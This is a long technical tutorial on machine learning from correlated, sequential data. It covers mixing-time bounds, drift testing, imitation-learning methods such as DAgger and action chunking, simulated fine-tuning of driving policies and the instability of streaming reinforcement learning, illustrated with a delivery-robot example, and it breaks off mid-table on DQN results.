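Autocorrelation describes how one chosen number varies with its own past values. Mixing describes more broadly how fast the whole past stops mattering. *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data* (Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2020) defines it for a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. The definition uses the largest difference, over all events, between an event's probability after t steps and its probability under the long-run distribution. The mixing time τ is the first t at which this difference is at most 1/4, whatever the starting state. After ten mixing times, the difference is below one in a thousand. A vehicle whose surroundings keep changing in ways that never reverse has no long-run distribution, and therefore no mixing time.

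The blocking argument uses mixing to carry i.i.d. bounds over to dependent data. Cut the log into 2m blocks of k frames each and set aside every second block. A gap of k frames now separates the remaining m blocks, so they are almost independent if k is much longer than the mixing time. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the m block averages, with a small correction for the remaining dependence. Doing the same with the blocks set aside, and adding the two chances of failure, gives

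P( |L̂ − L| ≥ ε ) ≤ 4·exp(−2mε²) + 2(m − 1)·β(k)

where β(k) measures the dependence that survives a gap of k frames. The bound has the same form as for i.i.d. data, except that m has replaced n.

One-minute blocks give m = 30 for the example hour. Even if β(k) is negligible, the 95% margin is about 27 percentage points, which is useless for an error rate near 2%. The margin is this wide partly because Hoeffding's inequality does not use the variance. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* points out that blocking with this inequality loses a factor of k even when the data are independent. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance of the blocks, avoids that loss at moderate confidence levels.

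Engineers can use blocks more simply to estimate the standard error, without a formal bound. The team calculates the error rate for each of the sixty minutes, then divides the standard deviation of those sixty rates by √60. In the example, the rates would have a standard deviation of about 5.5 percentage points, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 points, close to the autoregressive answer. This method doesn't require a model of the correlation, but the blocks must be much longer than the correlation time.

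### When dependence costs little, or helps

Correlated frames can slow learning less than they reduce the precision of an error estimate. Bresler and colleagues studied linear regression with d inputs, T observations and noise variance σ². With i.i.d. data, the error caused by noise can fall as σ²d/T. They proved that on Markov data with mixing time τ, no algorithm can do better than about τσ²d/T in the worst case. Keeping only one observation per mixing time achieves that rate, up to logarithmic factors.

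That worst case requires the noise to depend on the inputs, as happens when a linear model is fitted to a curved relationship. If the noise is independent, the factor τ disappears from this term, but the learner still needs a log that spans many mixing times to move away from a poor starting guess.

Dependence can even be an advantage when the task is to learn how a machine moves. Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Without Mixing*, studied the linear system

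Xₜ₊₁ = A·Xₜ + ηₜ

where X is the state, η is fresh Gaussian noise at every step and the matrix A describes the dynamics. They estimated A by ordinary least squares from a single run. Their main result requires that the learner observe the full state and that no eigenvalue of A exceed 1 in size, so that disturbances do not grow exponentially. With a one-dimensional state and a coefficient a clearly below 1 in size, the error shrinks in proportion to √((1 − |a|)/T). The closer |a| is to 1, the more slowly the system forgets and the easier a is to estimate.

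Estimates of a become more precise as |a| approaches 1 because disturbances linger and push the state far from zero, where the effect of a stands out against the new noise. Bounds based on mixing time predict the opposite, since the mixing time grows as |a| approaches 1. In a series of 36,000 values with a = 0.98, the average is ten times less precise than it would be for independent values, but the estimate of a is about five times more precise than it would be if the true coefficient were zero. *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) similarly gives an error bound that does not worsen as mixing slows, for systems whose next state depends on several earlier ones.

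The burn-in result of Ziemann and Tu, described earlier, carries the idea beyond linear systems. It requires the dependence to fade, though it may fade more slowly than exponentially. Its further technical condition, trajectory hypercontractivity, concerns the gap f between a candidate model and the true rule:

average of E‖f(Xₜ)‖⁴ ≤ C·(average of E‖f(Xₜ)‖²)^α, with α greater than 1

The averages are over the whole trajectory. The condition limits how wrong a candidate can be in rare moments when it is almost perfect the rest of the time. A Markov chain with finitely many states always meets the condition, but the constant C in their proof is 1 divided by the probability of the rarest state. If the rarest state is a child running out, and it occurs in one frame in 100,000, C is 100,000. The burn-in in their bounds grows with C, so the guarantee is weakest for the rare situations that matter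 most to safety.

*Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* allows for an incorrect model class and replaces the worst-case factor with the variance of the summed errors. That variance can still be large if a model's mistakes last for seconds at a time. The delivery team can expect to benefit most when it fits a model that predicts the next speed from the current speed and the brake command. Even then, a steady headwind would weaken the guarantee, because its effect on one frame predicts its effect on the next.

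### Testing a log for change over time

The calculation of n_eff also assumed that the data's statistical properties did not change during the hour. *Learning from Data Streams* (Read and Žliobaitė, 2022) treats drift separately from temporal dependence, and a log may have either without the other.

The simplest test for drift compares two windows, such as the first and last ten minutes. Cossu and colleagues distinguish tests that track a model's error rate, which suit concept drift, from tests that compare input distributions, which suit covariate shift. An error rate can rise even though the detector works as well as before, for example when it makes most of its mistakes on frames with pedestrians and the street gets busier. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, recommend separately tracking recall, here the share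 of frames with pedestrians that the detector catches, and specificity, the share of empty frames that it correctly leaves unmarked.

Correlation causes false alarms because it makes chance differences between windows larger than they would be if the frames were independent. Suppose the team compares average image brightness in the two windows, and brightness also has a correlation time of 5 seconds. Each window has 6,000 frames but an n_eff of about 60, so the i.i.d. formula gives a standard error ten times too small. A test designed to raise a false alarm in 5% of comparisons would raise one in about 84%.

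Popular benchmarks may not reveal the problem of serial dependence. *CaDrift* (2026) tested three popular generators of artificial drifting streams and found no serial correlation in any of them. It used the Ljung–Box test, which checks whether the autocorrelations at a range of lags are all zero.

A change-point test looks for a change at an unknown moment. For each possible moment, it measures how much better separate averages before and after that moment fit the log than a single average does. It reports a change if the largest improvement exceeds a threshold. Slow wandering in a correlated series can look like a run of small jumps. Romano and Fearnhead (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, warn that default methods can therefore substantially overestimate the number of changes. In a simulated sensor network, *A communication-efficient,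 online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) found that its own method always raised an alarm on autocorrelated data unless adjusted.

Raising the threshold is one remedy, but it also hides small changes. Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*, remove the predictable part of each reading first. With first-order correlation, they replace xₜ by

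yₜ = xₜ − ρ·xₜ₋₁

which leaves independent noise as long as the mean stays at zero. They estimate ρ from a stretch of data without changes and set the threshold by simulation, to give a chosen false-alarm rate over a fixed run length. In simulations with correlated data their test detected changes better than i.i.d. versions did.

When correlation is strong, the correction also removes most of a lasting shift in the mean. With ρ = 0.98, a sudden jump appears at full size in one frame of y, but only 2% of it remains in later frames. The test must account for this pattern, as theirs does. A change that builds up over several seconds is harder to find.

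In a short log, no test can fully separate slow correlation from change. In an hour recorded at dusk, brightness falls steadily, which looks like drift. In a year of logs, the same hour is part of a daily cycle, which Read and Žliobaitė would not count as drift because everyone knows it will repeat. The team should therefore compare windows from the same time of day on many days before concluding that the street has changed.

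### Moving so that the data are less dependent

A team can also reduce dependence while recording, by choosing how the robot moves. A system is ergodic if averages along one long run match averages over many separate runs. Ergodic control, introduced earlier, aims for this by matching the robot's path to a target distribution. Planners commonly measure the mismatch as

E = Σₖ Λₖ(cₖ − φₖ)²

where cₖ and φₖ are Fourier coefficients of the robot's path and of the target distribution, and the weights Λₖ give broad patterns more influence than fine detail. A planner that lowers E sends a mapping drone across the whole field several times instead of letting it finish one corner first. Two consecutive readings still resemble each other, because the drone cannot jump, but the log as a whole covers the field much as independent samples would.

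The method cannot supply information from outside the chosen region. Sun and colleagues give the example of a learner that must locate a hidden rectangle by testing points inside a fixed square. However many points it tests, it can recover only the part of the rectangle inside the square. They list choosing the target distribution as one of the field's open challenges.

Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey (2023), in *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning*, brought the idea into RL. Many RL methods explore by making actions more random, which does not necessarily make the states more varied. A heavy cart that barely responds to sideways pushes stays near its line however random the pushes are. Maximum diffusion RL therefore rewards variety in the states themselves, by maximising the expected sum of

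r(xₜ, uₜ) + (α/2)·log det C(xₜ)

Here r is the ordinary reward for action u in state x, and C summarises how the state varies over a short interval. The determinant of C is large when the robot's states spread out in every direction, and α sets how much that spread counts relative to the ordinary reward.

Berrueta and colleagues proved that a policy optimal for this objective produces ergodic motion, provided that some algorithm can learn a near-optimal policy from a reasonable number of samples. Given enough time, the robot then learns as much from one uninterrupted run as from many runs with resets. The theorems do not include an estimate of how long that takes, and the analysis does not account for neural network errors.

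All the experiments were simulations, with ten random seeds per condition. In one, a point mass had to reach a goal while the researchers made sideways movement progressively harder. Two leading RL methods eventually failed, but maximum diffusion RL still solved the task. On a three-link swimmer, it performed almost identically across seeds. Raising α from 1 to 100 improved the swimmer's results, but beyond 100 the swimmer spread out more and swam forward less. The researchers note that this threshold is generally hard to predict.

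Tests on a simulated four-legged robot called the ant showed a more serious limit. The ant can flip onto its back and stay there, which breaks ergodicity, so the guarantee no longer holds. Maximum diffusion RL still outperformed the other two methods when the ant had to learn in a single run, but its results varied more between seeds. Real robots can also break themselves or get stuck, and a delivery vehicle that drops off a high kerb may need someone to lift it back. The vehicle also can't wander across a busy pavement to collect varied images. Its team can more safely vary the routes and hours of its drives, which adds more distinct situations to the log without changing how the vehicle moves.

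## Collecting demonstrations when the policy's own mistakes decide what it sees

Driving more varied routes adds situations to the log, but a competent operator is still at the controls in all of them. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University met this problem in the late 1980s with ALVINN, one of the first neural networks to steer a road vehicle. It steered a converted van using a coarse camera image. Good drivers, like the delivery vehicle's operators, keep to the middle, so their driving gives a network almost no off-centre views or examples of steering back to the middle.

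Asking the driver to swerve on purpose is dangerous in traffic, and the network may learn to swerve as well as to recover. Pomerleau instead generated the missing views with software, which shifted and rotated each camera image to show the road as it would look if the van were further left or right, or pointing slightly off course. The software paired each new view with the steering direction that would bring the van back to the driver's path. The method relies on a guess about the shape of the ground, since one image does not contain the view from half a metre to the side. It also covers only the errors an engineer anticipates.

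### How mistakes add up over a drive

Suppose a drive has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the expected total cost under policy π. Let ε be the probability, averaged over the steps, that a cloned policy chooses a different action from the expert in a state the expert visits. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that

J(π) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

To see why, suppose the policy and the expert start in the same state and meet the same random events. As long as they choose the same actions, they stay in the same states, so the policy's chance of a mistake at each step is ε, the rate measured on the expert's log. The chance that they choose different actions at least once in T steps is therefore at most Tε. After they first differ, the log can't be used to predict how the policy will behave. At worst, it incurs a cost of 1 on every remaining step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying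 this by the Tε chance of differing gives T²ε.

A one-minute drive with ten decisions per second has T = 600. With an error rate of 0.01%, the bound allows 36 extra errors on average. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, as with i.i.d. data, the expected number would be 600 × 0.0001, or 0.06.

A policy reaches the bound if it makes all its mistakes at the start and cannot undo any of them. For example, a vehicle might drop off a high kerb at its first decision on 6% of its drives, then sit there for the full minute at a cost of 1 per step. Its average cost would be 36, but its error rate over the expert's states would be only 0.01% because it makes no other mistakes. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen, in which a wrong output can spoil the ones that follow. For the same error rate, his formula gives about 17 mistakes in 600 steps.

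Most slips on a pavement cost less than that. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a policy has error rate ε in the states that it visits itself, then

J(π) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

The proof replaces the expert with the policy one step at a time. Each replacement adds at most u times the chance of a mistake at that step, so the total added over T steps is at most uTε, or 0.06u in the example. If the expert can undo any mistake within a second, or ten steps, this bound is at most 0.6. If some mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as 600 and the bound goes back to 36.

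The delivery team cannot measure this second ε from its log of the operators' driving. To measure it, someone has to let the policy drive and then say what the right action would have been.

### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's algorithm DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects exactly those labels:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy.
2. In round i, drive with a mixture of the two. At each step the expert has control with probability βᵢ, and the current policy has it otherwise. Usually β₁ = 1, so the first round is an ordinary demonstration.
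3. Record every state on the way, together with the action the expert would choose there, whoever was in control.
4. Add the new pairs to D and keep all the old ones.
5. Train the next policy on the whole of D by supervised learning.
6. After N rounds, return the policy that does best in validation.

When the policy steers the delivery vehicle towards the kerb, D gains images from the edge of the kerb, paired with the operator's command to steer away. The next policy therefore trains on the situations its predecessor's mistakes led to. It trains on all the rounds together rather than only the latest, so it is the best choice in hindsight for all the data collected so far. The proof relies on this hindsight property.

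The guarantee depends on ε_N, the loss of the best single policy over the states that the algorithm visited in all N rounds. It requires a bounded, strongly convex loss and an expert share βᵢ that shrinks fast enough. After on the order of uT rounds, ignoring logarithms, at least one policy in the sequence has a cost of no more than J(expert) + uTε_N plus a constant. This bound assumes unlimited driving in every round. With a fixed number of drives per round, the theorem requires on the order of u²T² rounds, which is 360,000 for the one-minute drive even if u is 1. Deep networks also don't meet the convexity requirement, because their loss isn't convex in their weights. The theorem therefore gives a good reason to expect DAgger to work, but it isn't a practical guide to how many rounds a team needs. If no available policy can copy the expert in all the visited states, ε_N stays large however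 many rounds the team runs.

In experiments, the method needed far fewer rounds. Ross and colleagues had a human steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space, where the kart can fall off at any point. The policy was a linear function of a 25 × 19 pixel image. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps, since the human's laps were much alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which switches at random between the policies from different rounds, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

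In Super Mario Bros. the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned Mario often got stuck against one. DAgger fixed this by letting the learned policy reach those positions and recording what the planner would do there. Leaving the expert some control in the early rounds gave slightly better results, an average distance of 3,030 rather than 2,980 on stages about 4,250 long. Ross and colleagues suspect that without the expert's help, the early rounds collected too many near-identical frames of Mario stuck in one spot, like those a vehicle records while waiting at a red light.

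DAgger's advantage over cloning depends on how much of the input the policy controls. In a handwriting task where the only feedback was the previously predicted letter, cloning got 83.6% of characters right and DAgger got 85.5%.

### Human-gated DAgger on real machines

DAgger is difficult to use with a human expert. While the policy is driving, the person must keep giving steering commands that have no effect on the car, and people steer poorly when they cannot feel the effect of their steering. The policy must also be allowed to drive the car into bad situations. Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues (2025), in *RoaD*, call repeated relabelling by experts impractical for autonomous driving because it is expensive and can be unsafe.

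Kelly and colleagues proposed a human-gated version, HG-DAgger, in 2019 and tested it in simulation and on a real car. The policy drives while a person watches. When the person judges that the car is heading for trouble, they take full control, bring it back to safety and return control to the policy. Only the human driving is added to the dataset, and the training rounds otherwise continue as before.

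The human now feels the car respond while giving the labels, and can stop a mistake before it does damage. But the seconds before the takeover, when the policy was going wrong, get no labels. The data also depend on the supervisor's temperament. A nervous supervisor takes over before the vehicle has drifted and so records few recoveries. As the policy gets better, each correction takes longer to collect. If the delivery vehicle needs help once an hour, ten hours of watching yield ten corrections. Companies can spread this work by collecting interventions from a whole fleet.

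### When cloning needs no expert on call

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, questioned whether an interactive expert is worth the extra effort. They studied behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is also used to train language models. The loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability the policy gives to the expert's action.

Summed over a drive, this loss measures how probable the policy makes the expert's whole sequence of actions. A low value therefore limits the chance that policy and expert ever part. The older proof could bound that chance only by adding up errors over T steps, which is where one of its two factors of T came from. For n demonstrations and a finite set Π of candidate policies, Foster and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

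J(expert) − J(π) ≤ 8R·ln(2|Π|/δ)/n

Here J is the expected total reward and R is the range of possible totals. The number of steps does not appear in the bound. If the only reward is 1 for a delivered parcel, then 2,000 demonstrations and a million candidate policies give a bound of 0.07 at 95% confidence. The learned policy's success rate would be at most about 7 percentage points below the operators', whether a delivery takes a minute or an hour.

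The result requires that the expert be one of the candidates and always do the same thing in the same state. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical policies do, so that Π does not grow with the length of the drive. If each step has its own cost, R grows to T and the bound becomes linear in T. If the expert acts partly at random, the error shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n.

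Foster and colleagues also proved that in some problems where mistakes are easy to recover from, no method can do better than order T/n, even if it can question the expert at any time. DAgger therefore has no general advantage under these conditions. It can still help when no policy in the candidate set matches the expert, which is likely when a human operator sees and remembers more than the vehicle's camera records. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with the simulated walking robot Walker2d and the Atari game BeamRider, cloned policies did no worse on longer tasks.

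### Why steering angles are harder than chess moves

A policy can match an expert's chess move exactly, but steering angles are continuous. A policy that outputs 3.01 degrees when the expert chose 3.00 has already deviated, so the probability that it deviates at some point is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that this difference can be severe. They considered machines that are exponentially stable, meaning that the effect of a push dies away exponentially fast, both with the expert in control and with no feedback. In some of these problems, even though the expert's behaviour is smooth and deterministic, any smooth, deterministic policy learnt from demonstrations alone makes larger errors in use than on the expert's states, by a factor that grows exponentially with the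 number of steps. Adding the same random noise in every state does not help. For example, a deviation of one millimetre that grows by 1% per step reaches 39 centimetres after 600 steps.

Even a stable machine can behave this way. The proof uses two possible machines, each with its own expert, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which machine it has. Each expert steadies its own machine but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe on both, but it would not imitate the expert. A learner that imitates well must respond to deviations, and on at least one of the machines its response makes them grow.

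Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind. Cloning with a squared-error loss performed very badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random start, did better, especially when it committed to 4 or 8 actions at a time. Sending random commands or none produced larger errors at first, but eventually smaller errors than every learnt policy, because the system settled by itself.

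The theorem describes worst cases, so it does not conflict with the good results on Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. It also does not rule out avoiding the exponential growth with a policy that is non-smooth, uses memory, or varies its randomness from state to state. Simple cloning works if the expert's demonstrations are spread out enough around the usual path. But if the machine is unstable without feedback, no algorithm can avoid the exponential growth in the worst case from ordinary demonstrations alone.

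### Chunks of actions and noisy demonstrations

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) study two of these remedies in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions from one observation and the robot carries them out before looking again. Robotics teams already used it widely, often to plan further ahead or to give a slow network time to compute. Zhang and colleagues show that it can also stop errors from compounding.

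Their condition is that the machine is stable in open loop, that is, without feedback from the policy. Take two runs with states x and x′ and commands u and u′. The distance between them must satisfy

‖xₜ − x′ₜ‖ ≤ C·ρᵗ⁻¹·‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + C·Σₖ ρᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵏ·‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖

with ρ below 1 and the sum running over all earlier steps. Differences in the starting point and in past commands then fade at the rate ρ. Frequent bad feedback can keep feeding a deviation, while a chunk gives the deviation time to fade. The chunk only needs to be long enough for this fading to win, and the required length grows slowly, as a logarithm of the constants that describe the system. The error over the whole run is then at most a constant times the error on the expert's states, however long the run. The proof also assumes that the policy would be stable on the machine model that its own predictions imply.

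Robot arms often meet the stability condition because the policy commands a position for the gripper and a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards it. In a simulated tool-hanging task with 100 demonstrations, success rose sharply when the robot executed slightly longer chunks. Predicting a long chunk but using only its first action did not give the same benefit.

During demonstrations on machines that are unstable without feedback, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's commands before the machine executes them, but record the commands without the noise. The noise pushes the machine off course, so the log includes the expert's corrections. Noise of equal strength in every direction is enough, because it pushes the machine furthest in the directions where a policy's errors would grow fastest.

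Some demonstrations must be free of noise. On a nonlinear machine, noisy runs drift away from the normal path, and a policy trained only on them never learns that path precisely. If half the demonstrations are noisy and half are noise-free, the error over a run grows at most linearly with the run's length T instead of exponentially. This holds if the expert, the machine and the learnt policy are smooth, the expert keeps the machine stable, and the noise is not too strong.

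The theorems about cloning, DAgger and these two remedies are compatible because they assume different things:

| Result | Main conditions | How the error can grow with T |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell's bound for cloning | Known error rate on the expert's states; mistakes may be irreversible | Up to T² |
| DAgger, Ross and colleagues | Expert labels the policy's own states; one mistake costs at most u | uT |
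| Log-loss cloning, Foster and colleagues | Deterministic expert among the candidates; same parameters at every step | Not at all for a fixed reward range; linearly if every step counts |
| Smooth policies with at most fixed noise, Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions; stable machine; ordinary demonstrations only | Exponentially in the worst case |
| Any policy, Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions; machine may be unstable; ordinary demonstrations only | Exponentially in the worst case |
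| Action chunking, Zhang and colleagues | Machine stable without feedback; long enough chunks | Not at all |
| Noise injection, Zhang and colleagues | Machine stable under the expert; smooth system; noisy and clean demonstrations | At most linearly |

Zhang and colleagues tested noise injection on two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah (a flat, two-legged body) and Humanoid, using a trained network as the expert for each. On HalfCheetah, strong enough noise improved the cloned policy about as much as DAgger did, although the team collected all its data in one go, without running the learnt policy. Noise of that strength also matched DART, an older method that shapes the noise to resemble the policy's own errors.

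In one test, the highest noise level changed each motor command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Recording the clean commands still improved the policy at that level, but recording the noisy ones ruined it. The exact share of clean runs mattered little once there were enough noisy ones. Action chunking performed very badly on HalfCheetah, as the theory predicts for a body that needs constant feedback.

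On Humanoid, plain noise was more reliable than either DAgger or DART. Early DAgger policies performed so badly that their runs could supply poor training states, and DART's shaped noise could be too aggressive. The published Humanoid curves have no error bars, so small differences between the methods mean little. Both tests also used an expert that instantly gives a perfect answer in any state. A person driving by remote control reacts late, and no team would add noise of that size on a pavement full of people. Zhang and colleagues doubt that equal noise in all directions suits very dexterous robots.

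### Fine-tuning driving policies on their own simulated drives

Simulation removes the danger of letting a bad policy drive, and since 2025 several groups have used it to correct driving policies on their own rollouts. Much of this work uses AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from NVIDIA that reconstructs recorded drives in 3D and renders what the cameras would have seen from positions the recording car never reached. ALVINN shifted its camera images for the same purpose, but with a much cruder model of the scene. AlpaSim's images still get worse as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path. The methods differ mainly in how they find the right action for a state no human visited.

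Garcia-Cobo and colleagues use the recorded human drive to guide the simulated car. At each decision, their policy proposes 64 possible paths, and the car follows the one closest to the human's. If even that path is more than 3 metres from the human's on average, the car gradually returns to the human's path over three seconds. The policy then trains on the resulting drives as if they were demonstrations.

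They started from a vision-language-action model that had learnt from 20,000 hours of human driving, and tested it on 920 scenes not used in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on human-guided rollouts raised the distance between incidents from 0.44 to 0.63 kilometres and cut the share of scenes with an at-fault collision from 5.3% to 2.4%. More cloning on real data did not help, and cloning the human drives as the simulator renders them raised the distance to only 0.50 kilometres. Rollouts without the human guide raised it to only 0.48, probably because the policy was copying its own mistakes. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2025) used a related method in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* to make a traffic simulation model with 7 million parameters outperform one with 102 million.

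A human's path is less and less useful as a guide the further the car strays from it. Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026), in *OPTED*, therefore train a teacher by reinforcement learning in a fast simulator without images, where it sees a map and the exact positions of other vehicles. The camera-based policy then drives in AlpaSim, and the teacher supplies the right continuation from each state it reaches. This is DAgger with a program as the expert. They fine-tuned two published models, LTFv6 and VaVAM, on 1,669 scenes and tested them on 441 others. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres from the human's route. Otherwise its score depends on progress:

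| Training | LTFv6 score (%) | VaVAM score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 26.5 | 3.9 |
| Cloning the human drives as rendered | 12.8 | 25.2 |
| Rollouts that blend back to the human's path | 32.9 | 30.7 |
| Teacher labels on free rollouts | 41.8 | 37.1 |

Cloning alone gave VaVAM 21 of its 33 points of improvement, so most of its gain came from adapting to the simulator's images and scenes. LTFv6 got worse with cloning, and its whole gain depended on closed-loop training. But LTFv6 also went from causing a collision in 10% of scenes to 23%. Da Col and colleagues explain that it drove further before a scene ended, and that the distance between collisions stayed about the same.

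They also compared the method with direct reinforcement learning, in a simulator without images. Learning from the teacher took 6,800 episodes to reach 95% of the teacher's score, while reinforcement learning took 6.2 million. Training the teacher had required 22 million episodes, but these need little compute without rendering. Two teachers with a memory of earlier states scored higher than the memoryless one, but their students drove shorter distances between infractions. Such teachers rely on a history that is missing from the states the student supplies. NVIDIA now offers AlpaGym, software for running reinforcement learning directly on AlpaSim rollouts. It needs no teacher but must render every attempt.

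*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a good starting model may need little further training. It adapts openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that can keep a car in its lane and follow other cars but cannot turn at junctions. The teacher is a simple geometric rule that draws a smooth path from wherever the policy has put the car, returning it to the route within two to three seconds unless this would require too sharp a turn or bring the car too close to something.

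The average score on 433 test scenes rose from 0.377 to 0.907 after about 34 hours of computing on a single graphics card. Training on human logs alone raised it to 0.766, and five rounds of closed-loop training added 0.142, with only 0.027 of that coming from the last three rounds. Leaving the corrective examples out of the final training lowered the score by 0.117. Leaving out human frames seen from an artificially shifted position lowered it by 0.063, even though all the rollouts remained, so ALVINN's trick is still useful alongside real rollouts. The scores are somewhat inflated because Gao and colleagues chose their method on the same 433 scenes, but an earlier version came third in NVIDIA's 2026 driving challenge, which used a private test set.

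Braking did not improve, and front collisions stayed between 12 and 18 scenes in every variant of the training. A hand-written rule for following the car ahead prevented most of them, and without it they rose from 15 scenes to 76. The training gave the policy no examples of slowing down, and AlpaSim would be a poor place to learn it because other road users replay their recorded movements and do not react. A car that stops correctly but sets off late may be hit from behind by a recorded car. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), which improved a driving policy in the CARLA simulator, has a related weakness. It checks whether the expert can still solve a situation before asking the expert for a correction, but the check assumes that nearby traffic will not react.

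None of these results comes from a real road. The nearest substitute is a test in which Garcia-Cobo and colleagues moved their policy to a different kind of scene reconstruction. Its score fell from 0.75 to 0.58, still well above the original model's 0.33.

### Choosing a method for a given machine

Plain cloning takes the least expert time and puts nobody at extra risk. It is a reasonable first choice for a machine that settles by itself, or when demonstrations from many operators with different habits already cover the area around the usual path. Shifted camera views require only extra computing, so the delivery team should add them in any case.

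Action chunking also needs no new data, but it suits a robot arm under position control better than the delivery vehicle. At 1.5 metres per second, a vehicle pointing one degree off course drifts another 2.6 centimetres sideways every second until something corrects it. Having the policy output positions for a low-level controller to track would bring the vehicle closer to the stable case. Even then, with one-second chunks, the vehicle would travel 1.5 metres before the policy received a new observation of the pavement, so a separate system would have to brake for pedestrians.

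Noise injection takes one round of extra demonstrations and suits machines that need constant feedback. The team could try it with small steering disturbances on an empty, wide pavement, but not beside a high kerb, where a disturbance could do damage the operator cannot undo. HG-DAgger takes much more of the operators' time. It makes sense where someone has to supervise the vehicle anyway, and it is the only one of these methods that gathers human corrections for the mistakes the current policy makes on real streets.

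Simulated rollouts save that time and carry no physical risk, but they require reconstructed scenes and a teacher that can cope with any state the policy reaches. They could teach the delivery vehicle to recover from the edge of the kerb. Teaching it to slow down for people who change their minds would require simulated pedestrians that react to the vehicle.

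## Why training on a live stream becomes unstable, and what steadies it

The methods so far collect data first and train afterwards, even when they repeat the cycle many times. A machine that trains while it works has to learn from data in roughly the order they arrive, and each update affects the data it collects next. This kind of training can fail abruptly, making a working policy useless within hours. Several mechanisms can cause such failures, and each has its own symptom and remedy.

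### Batches that show a single scene

A network that trains on frames as they arrive has the same problem as one that trains on an unshuffled log. Suppose the delivery vehicle updates its network on each batch of 32 consecutive frames, recorded at 10 frames per second. With the 5-second correlation time from the earlier example, each batch has an effective sample size of about 1.2. The network uses the same weights on every street, so ten minutes of training on a tree-lined avenue may make it worse at crossing the market square.

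When training on a live stream becomes unstable, the loss falls on incoming frames while it rises on a fixed set of frames from other places. A team that watches only the loss on incoming frames will think training is going well.

A replay buffer mixes old and new experience in each batch. At 10 frames per second, a buffer of a million frames holds about 28 hours of driving. Frames drawn from it at random are usually hours apart, so a batch of 32 is nearly equivalent to 32 independent frames if the routes were varied. Averaging the gradients over a mixed batch also evens out their differences, which makes the updates steadier. A gradient lists how strongly an output or a loss responds to each weight. Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood (2024) point out in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* that the gradients of successive single samples can point in very different directions, which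 makes it hard to find one step size that suits them all.

The buffer also slows adaptation to change. After staff load a heavy parcel, an hour of driving replaces only 3.6% of the full buffer, so a typical batch has about one frame from the loaded vehicle and 31 that show the old response. A smaller buffer adapts faster but brings back some of the correlation. Another option is to reserve a fixed share of each batch for recent data.

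Replay also requires a learning method that can use actions an older policy chose. VLA developers use replay for another purpose, to preserve old skills. Some fleets pool their experience in one buffer.

### Targets that move with the network

In behaviour cloning, the target for each frame is the operator's recorded action, which never changes. Many RL methods instead train a value function, a network that predicts the total future reward, and they use the network's own predictions to build the targets. Suppose the robot takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is

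δ = r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Training moves Q(s, a), the predicted total reward after taking action a in state s, towards the target r + γ·max Q(s′, a′). Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The states s and s′ are usually moments apart and look alike, so an update that raises Q(s, a) tends to raise Q(s′, a′) too, which moves the target away as the prediction approaches it.

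In a textbook example of this instability, a value function has a single weight w and predicts w in one state and 2w in the next. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. Training only on the step between these two states changes w by α(2γw − w), where α is the step size. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, every update multiplies w by 1.098, and the prediction doubles about every seven updates. Training on what happens after the second state would pull w back down. The risk of divergence is therefore greatest when the data cover one stretch of experience much more densely than the stretch that follows it, as data from a live stream often do.

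When training becomes unstable, predicted values climb far beyond any reward the robot could earn. To slow the climb, engineers calculate the targets with a second copy of the value network, called a target network. They freeze the copy for many updates, then replace its weights with the current ones. In the example, w would rise to 1.98 times its old value and stay there until the next replacement. If engineers replace the weights every 10,000 updates, the prediction doubles about every 10,000 updates instead of every seven. It still grows, but experience from other states has much more time to correct it.

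Both devices became standard after 2015, when DeepMind's program DQN used them to learn Atari games from screen images. DeepMind also trained versions without one or both of them, for 10 million frames each, and kept the best average score from three learning rates:

| Game | Both | Replay only | Target network only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 316.8 | 240.7 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
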